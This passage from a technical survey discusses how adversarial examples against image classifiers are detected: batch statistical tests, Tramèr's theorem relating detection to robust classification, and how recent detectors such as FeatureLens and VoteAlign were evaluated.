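Even plain MMD did far better here than in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, so the new statistics are only part of the reason for the better results. MMD also benefited from working on hidden features, and the perturbations were larger. A limit of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.87, about five times that of a typical Carlini–Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10.

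The results against adaptive attacks are encouraging. An attacker could suppress the spread fairly easily, but found it harder to make the features respond normally to noise while still fooling the classifier. Larger batches also restored the lost power. But these results cover only one family of adaptive attacks, designed by the people who built the detector. The dropout detector also looked good at this stage, and a combined statistic may be hard to attack only because it is awkward to optimise.

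#### When most of the batch is clean

An attacker's images usually arrive mixed with other people's. USAD detected the unaware attack every time when given ten attacked images alone, but its power fell to 0.350 when the ten were mixed with 40 clean images. The variance discrepancy alone did better on the mixed batch, at 0.778. Combining the statistics evidently makes the test more resistant to adaptive attacks but less sensitive to rare ones.

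In the toy example, detection takes far more images when only some of them are attacked. If a share $\pi$ of the batch is attacked, the batch's average shifts only $\pi$ times as much, while the noise in that average falls with the square root of the number of images. The batch therefore has to be about $1/\pi^2$ times as large to give the same signal-to-noise ratio. Ten images are enough when all are attacked, but we need 250 if a fifth are attacked and 100,000 if one in a hundred is. At the earlier rate of 100 attacked images per million, we would need about a billion. Pooling is much more useful if the defender can group images by sender.

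False alarms also add up. A service that tests a million images in batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests, so at a false alarm rate of 5%, about 1,000 clean batches would set off the alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also detect fewer attacks. Zhou and colleagues add that the test responds to any difference between distributions, so a harmless change in the incoming images can set it off if it affects the same statistics. The guarantee on false alarms holds only while the reference set resembles the clean images that the service receives.

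An alarm applies to the whole batch and does not show which images were attacked. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to the result, but the guarantee does not extend to this ranking. They suggest using the test to trigger other defences or human inspection.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A detector only has to flag an attacked input, not classify it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if we ignore computing time, this makes detection easier by at most a factor of two in the size of the perturbation.

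In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it gives $x$ the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything. From any such detector we can build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have moved up to $\epsilon/2$ away from $x$, the classifier works as follows:

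1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come up empty, because the original image $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

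$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts $x'$, it labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore correct on every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. It is robust at half the detector's distance on at least as many images, and it needs no extra training data.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose we send 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because the result is not a valid message. But they can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000.

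Conversely, we can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. Both constructions are usually far too slow to use, because they require an exhaustive search of a region in thousands of dimensions.

#### Checking published claims

Researchers can use the theorem to compare detectors with robust classifiers, which they have tested much more thoroughly. For each of 14 published detectors, Tramèr added up the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. If the published rates hold for every attack, the total is an upper limit on the share of images for which the defence fails. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time.

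- One CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 implied an accuracy of at least 75% under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 2.9. The theorem turns this into a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%.
- The original detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality implied 99% on MNIST at an L2 norm of 4.2. The best classifier had 72% at half that distance.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's results implied 76% at an L∞ limit of 10/255, against 30% for the best ImageNet classifier at 5/255. This comparison is looser, because they tested their PCA detector on the smaller pictures of Tiny-ImageNet.

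A detector from 2021 implied a robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 norm of 8.9, and its designers had tested it against adaptive attacks. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could correctly flag, so the adaptive attacks must have been too weak.

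Tramèr treats results against particular attacks as claims about all attacks, which some of the detectors' designers may not have intended. Most of them had not tested adaptive attacks. He argues that anyone who claims near-perfect detection of every attack within a given limit is also claiming a breakthrough in robust classification, and should expect the same scrutiny. The classifiers in his comparison date from 2022 or earlier, so anyone proposing a new detector should compare it with newer classifiers.

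#### What the theorem leaves open

The implied classifier is slow, so a good detector could in principle exist even without a good practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. Nobody knows how to use a slow search at test time to make classifiers more robust.

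Results for certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within the limit succeeds, fit the theorem closely. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites has 39% accuracy at 4/255. A certified detector by other researchers reached 37% at 8/255 and runs efficiently, so the factor of two can be a real gain in practice.

The proof also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The theorem does not apply to adversarial patches under their usual measure, the number of adjacent pixels covered, because that measure does not obey the inequality. The theorem also does not rule out a detector that works well against unaware attackers, or one that catches most of an adaptive attacker's images once the attacker has sent dozens. Zhou and colleagues' test does not conflict with the theorem, because it is not claimed to catch a single attacked image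 in an otherwise clean batch.

### How recent detectors were tested

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner advised designers to use the strongest known attacks, to show that an informed attacker fails, to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and to test on more than MNIST. Three detectors from late 2025 and 2026 followed this advice to different degrees.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from an image's pixels, such as the share of fine detail and the directions of its edges, and passes them to a small classifier. When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector was 97.8% to 99.85% accurate on an even mix of clean and attacked images. On attacks it had not seen in training, it was 86.2% to 99.6% accurate. The paper cites Tramèr's theorem as a sign of how hard detection is, but its experiments include no attacker who knows about the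 detector.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that their features separate clean from adversarial images. It shows that if the features of a clean image and its attacked copy differ enough, some linear rule separates the two. But some linear rule separates any two distinct points. A detector needs one rule that works for all images, and the proof does not provide it.

VoteAlign, Wan and Yang's detector for CLIP, went through a stricter test. Wan and Yang set its threshold on 50,000 clean images, using a method that gives 95% confidence that the actual false positive rate is below their 0.1% target, if future clean images come from the same distribution. They tested against five attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks on classifiers. Using several attacks revealed a weakness in the best competing detector, which caught between 95.6% and 99.8% of the images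 from four of them but only 59.1% from the fifth.

If VoteAlign's detection rate of at least 99.48% held for every possible attack within 3/255, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier that withstands attacks of up to 1.5/255 and loses less than one percentage point of CLIP's ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on clean images by 11 points, though the task was different. Wan and Yang claim only that VoteAlign works against attacks like those they tested, none of which was designed to evade it. Of the three, only USAD was tested against an attacker trying to evade it.
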